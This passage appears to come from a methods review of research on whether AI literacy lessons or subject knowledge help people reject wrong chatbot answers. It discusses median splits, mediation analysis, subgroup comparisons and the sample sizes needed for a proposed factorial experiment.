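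Training can also improve judgement without moving the threshold much. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested whether analysts could tell AI-generated images from real ones. After training, their discrimination (d') rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their threshold (c) moved by only 0.12, which could be chance (p = 0.230). There is therefore little sign that the training simply taught them to call everything fake, even though it showed them 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. Practice may account for some of the gain, because the study compared the same analysts before and after training. Spotting a fake photograph is also a different skill from catching a false statement in a chatbot's answer.

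Even a perfectly randomised lesson has several parts that could each have an effect, though. It may teach facts about models, give people practice, and hint that the researchers expect them to find errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, a lesson in which people played the part of a model in training raised their scores on an AI literacy questionnaire. The gains were largest for data literacy, followed by programming and understanding concepts. Scores for recognising AI persuasion and for resisting its influence hardly changed. The total score alone would not show these differences, so if such a lesson made people accept fewer wrong answers, we could not tell from a rise in the total which part of AI literacy was responsible.

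The choice of questions affects what a study can show as much as the lesson does. Bo and colleagues avoided questions that depend on specialised knowledge because they wanted tasks that an ordinary person could reason through. That was sensible for testing warnings and highlighting, but it means the study can't show whether knowing a subject makes a warning more useful.

Researchers can also assign subject knowledge at random, as Dikmen and Burns did when they gave expert knowledge to some of their investors. Those investors trusted the assistant less and over-relied on it less, but this could be because they checked the content of its advice or because they were warier in general. How they treated its correct advice would help to distinguish these explanations. Having expert notes at hand is also different from having learned a subject, though it may be closer to how an ordinary person could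 get help.

### Splitting a sample by both traits

Jung and colleagues describe their energy study as a "2×2 factorial design" that manipulates both kinds of knowledge. In a factorial experiment, researchers assign people to every combination of two treatments, but Jung and colleagues sorted people by traits they already had. The study is therefore correlational for both kinds of knowledge, and its groups may also differ in age, education, ability and anything else associated with knowing about energy or using chatbots.

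Splitting the sample at the median also treats somebody just above the median like the top scorer and somebody just below it like the bottom scorer. For a score that follows a bell curve, this reduces its correlation with anything else to about 80% of its value and loses roughly as much precision as discarding a third of the participants. In a worked example with 50 observations, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 after the split, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.46.

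Lost precision at least makes researchers too cautious, but splitting two traits at the median can also make an effect appear where there is none, as Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996) point out in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*. Suppose only AI literacy protects people, but subject knowledge correlates with it at 0.5. Among people above the median on AI literacy, those also above the median on subject knowledge average 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on AI literacy, and the rest average 0.6. The group with more subject knowledge will therefore do better, and a researcher who believes the split has made AI literacy equal will credit subject knowledge. This probably matters little in Jung and colleagues' sample, where the two traits were only weakly related. It would matter more in a study of, say, radiologists who had learned about AI as part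 of their training.

### Comparing one clear result with one unclear one

Some studies have found that subject knowledge protects against wrong answers, and some have found no clear benefit from an AI lesson. These results don't establish that subject knowledge is the better safeguard, because a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* (Gelman, 2005) illustrates this with a simple example. One experiment finds an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant. Another finds an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which is not. The difference between the two effects is 15, but its standard error is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so chance could easily explain it.

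The Estonian result is about as imprecise as that of Gelman's second experiment. Pupils who read the lesson accepted 7 percentage points fewer wrong suggestions, but if we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% interval runs from 23 points fewer to 9 points more. The lesson may have had no effect on over-reliance or reduced it a good deal.

The same mistake is possible within a single study. Jung and colleagues found a significant link with AI literacy but not with subject knowledge, and in their abstract they attribute the difference between the groups to AI literacy rather than subject knowledge. To support that, they would have to compare the two effects directly. In *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) simulated clinical trials and tested the treatment separately in two groups of patients. Depending on the kind of trial, between 7% and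 64% of simulations gave a significant effect in only one group.

A direct comparison also requires testing both kinds of knowledge on the same task. If one study tests an AI lesson on mathematics puzzles and another tests medical training on mammograms, the studies differ in so many ways that even a large and certain difference between the two effects would be hard to interpret.

### What mediation analysis can add

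Researchers often use mediation analysis to study why a lesson works. It divides the lesson's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step, such as spending more time on each answer, and a part that doesn't. Chetty and Imai (2025), in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, call these the indirect and direct effects. The direct effect is the effect the lesson would still have if the intermediate step stayed the same.

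*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, the French workshop study, gives enough figures for a rough estimate. Pupils whose d' for telling good prompts from poor ones was one unit higher scored 1.76 points more out of 20 on their final answers. The workshop group's average d' was 0.25 higher, which corresponds to 0.44 points (0.25 × 1.76). The gap between the groups was 1.09 points, so better judgement of prompts seems to account for about 40% of the workshop's benefit.

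But pupils who are good at science probably judge science prompts better and also write better answers, with or without a workshop, and this could explain some or all of the 1.76 points. The difference in d' between the groups could also be due to chance. Assigning pupils to the workshop at random would have made the groups alike in science ability, but within each group, the pupils with a high d' would still have been better at science. Random assignment therefore gives a trustworthy estimate of the workshop's total effect, but not of how much of that effect comes from a higher d'.

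The effort explanation is also hard to test, because time is an imperfect measure of effort. If experts keep their advantage after a researcher adjusts for time, effort could still explain it. Some people take a long time to answer because they are careful and others because they are stuck, so two people who both spent two minutes may have made quite different efforts.

It would be better to change the intermediate step deliberately, for example by giving everyone exactly 60 seconds or requiring half of them to look up a source. This still isn't a complete answer, since an order to look something up may also make people suspect that the answer is wrong. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warn that mediation analysis without experiments is likely to be biased and that experiments can't remove every threat. Rohrer and colleagues (2022) likewise think that a single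 study can rarely settle how an effect comes about. (Xu and colleagues suggest that expertise "could be a mediator" of physicians' resistance, but they did not test this.)

### The missing experiment

None of the studies described so far randomly assigned both kinds of knowledge and then measured how people treat right and wrong answers. Such a study could randomly assign people to four groups. One group would take a lesson on a narrow subject, such as gout, another would take a lesson on where language models fail, a third would take both, and a fourth would take neither. Anyone who took fewer than two lessons would spend the remaining time reading about an unrelated topic. A test at the end would show whether people had learned the material, because a weak result might otherwise only mean that one of the lessons was badly written.

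Everyone would then answer questions about gout and about something neither lesson covered, such as rental contracts. Before seeing the AI's answer, they would give their own and say how sure they were. Each question would come in two versions, one with a right AI answer and one with a wrong one, and each person would see one version at random, so that the right and wrong answers would belong to equally difficult questions. In both subjects, only some of the questions should be of the kind that the AI lesson warned about.

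If the subject lesson reduced over-reliance only on gout questions, and mostly among people whose unaided answers had improved, that would be good evidence for content checking. If people accepted fewer chatbot answers in general, both right and wrong, that would suggest wariness. If they kept their own wrong answers when they felt confident in them, confidence would be a better explanation. To test whether effort explains the benefit of the lessons, the researchers could give a random half of the participants a fixed time for every question and see whether the benefit shrank.

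Such an experiment needs a lot of people. Suppose a lesson lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 40%, and each person judges one wrong answer. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.4 × 0.6/n) = 0.7/√n

To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Setting 0.10 equal to 2.8 × 0.7/√n gives n = 384 per group. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, or about 390 people per group and 780 in all. The same 780 people can test both lessons if half take the AI lesson and half of each resulting group takes the subject lesson, which makes four groups of 195.

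By comparison, the Estonian pupils made 144 judgements of wrong suggestions between them. Even if all of these judgements were independent, an experiment of that size would detect a 10-point fall less than a quarter of the time.

Testing whether the lessons work better together takes a much larger experiment. Suppose the AI lesson reduces acceptance by 5 points on its own and by 15 points in people who have also taken the subject lesson. Its average effect is 10 points, and the interaction, meaning the difference between its two effects, is also 10. Estimating the interaction means comparing four groups rather than two halves of the sample, which doubles the standard error, so detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect, or about 3,100. If the two effects were 7.5 and 12.5 points, the interaction would be only 5 points and the experiment would need about 12,500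 people. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the required total also quadruples each time the interaction halves, from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624.

A smaller experiment would probably miss the interaction. Brookes and colleagues found that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect has only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size. Gelman puts the chance at 10% for an interaction half that size, and statistically significant estimates would on average be more than three times the true size.

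A study needs fewer people if each person judges more answers. If everyone judged ten wrong answers, and one person's judgements were moderately similar (an intraclass correlation of 0.2), each judgement would add less new information, but about 220 people would be enough to detect the lessons' average effects and 870 to detect the 10-point interaction. Participants would also need to judge ten right answers to show whether a lesson reduces acceptance of wrong answers *more* than acceptance of right ones. This again means comparing two differences, so it could take up to about twice as many people as detecting the fall in over-reliance alone.

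Researchers can't assign people to medical school at random, and a short lesson on gout doesn't give anyone a rheumatologist's expertise. They could better isolate the effect of expertise by giving doctors and lawyers the same medical and legal questions. Each group would be experts on one set and novices on the other, so greater age, ability or caution in one profession should affect its answers to both sets. If doctors resisted wrong answers better than lawyers in medicine and worse in law, knowledge of the subject would be by far the most likely reason.
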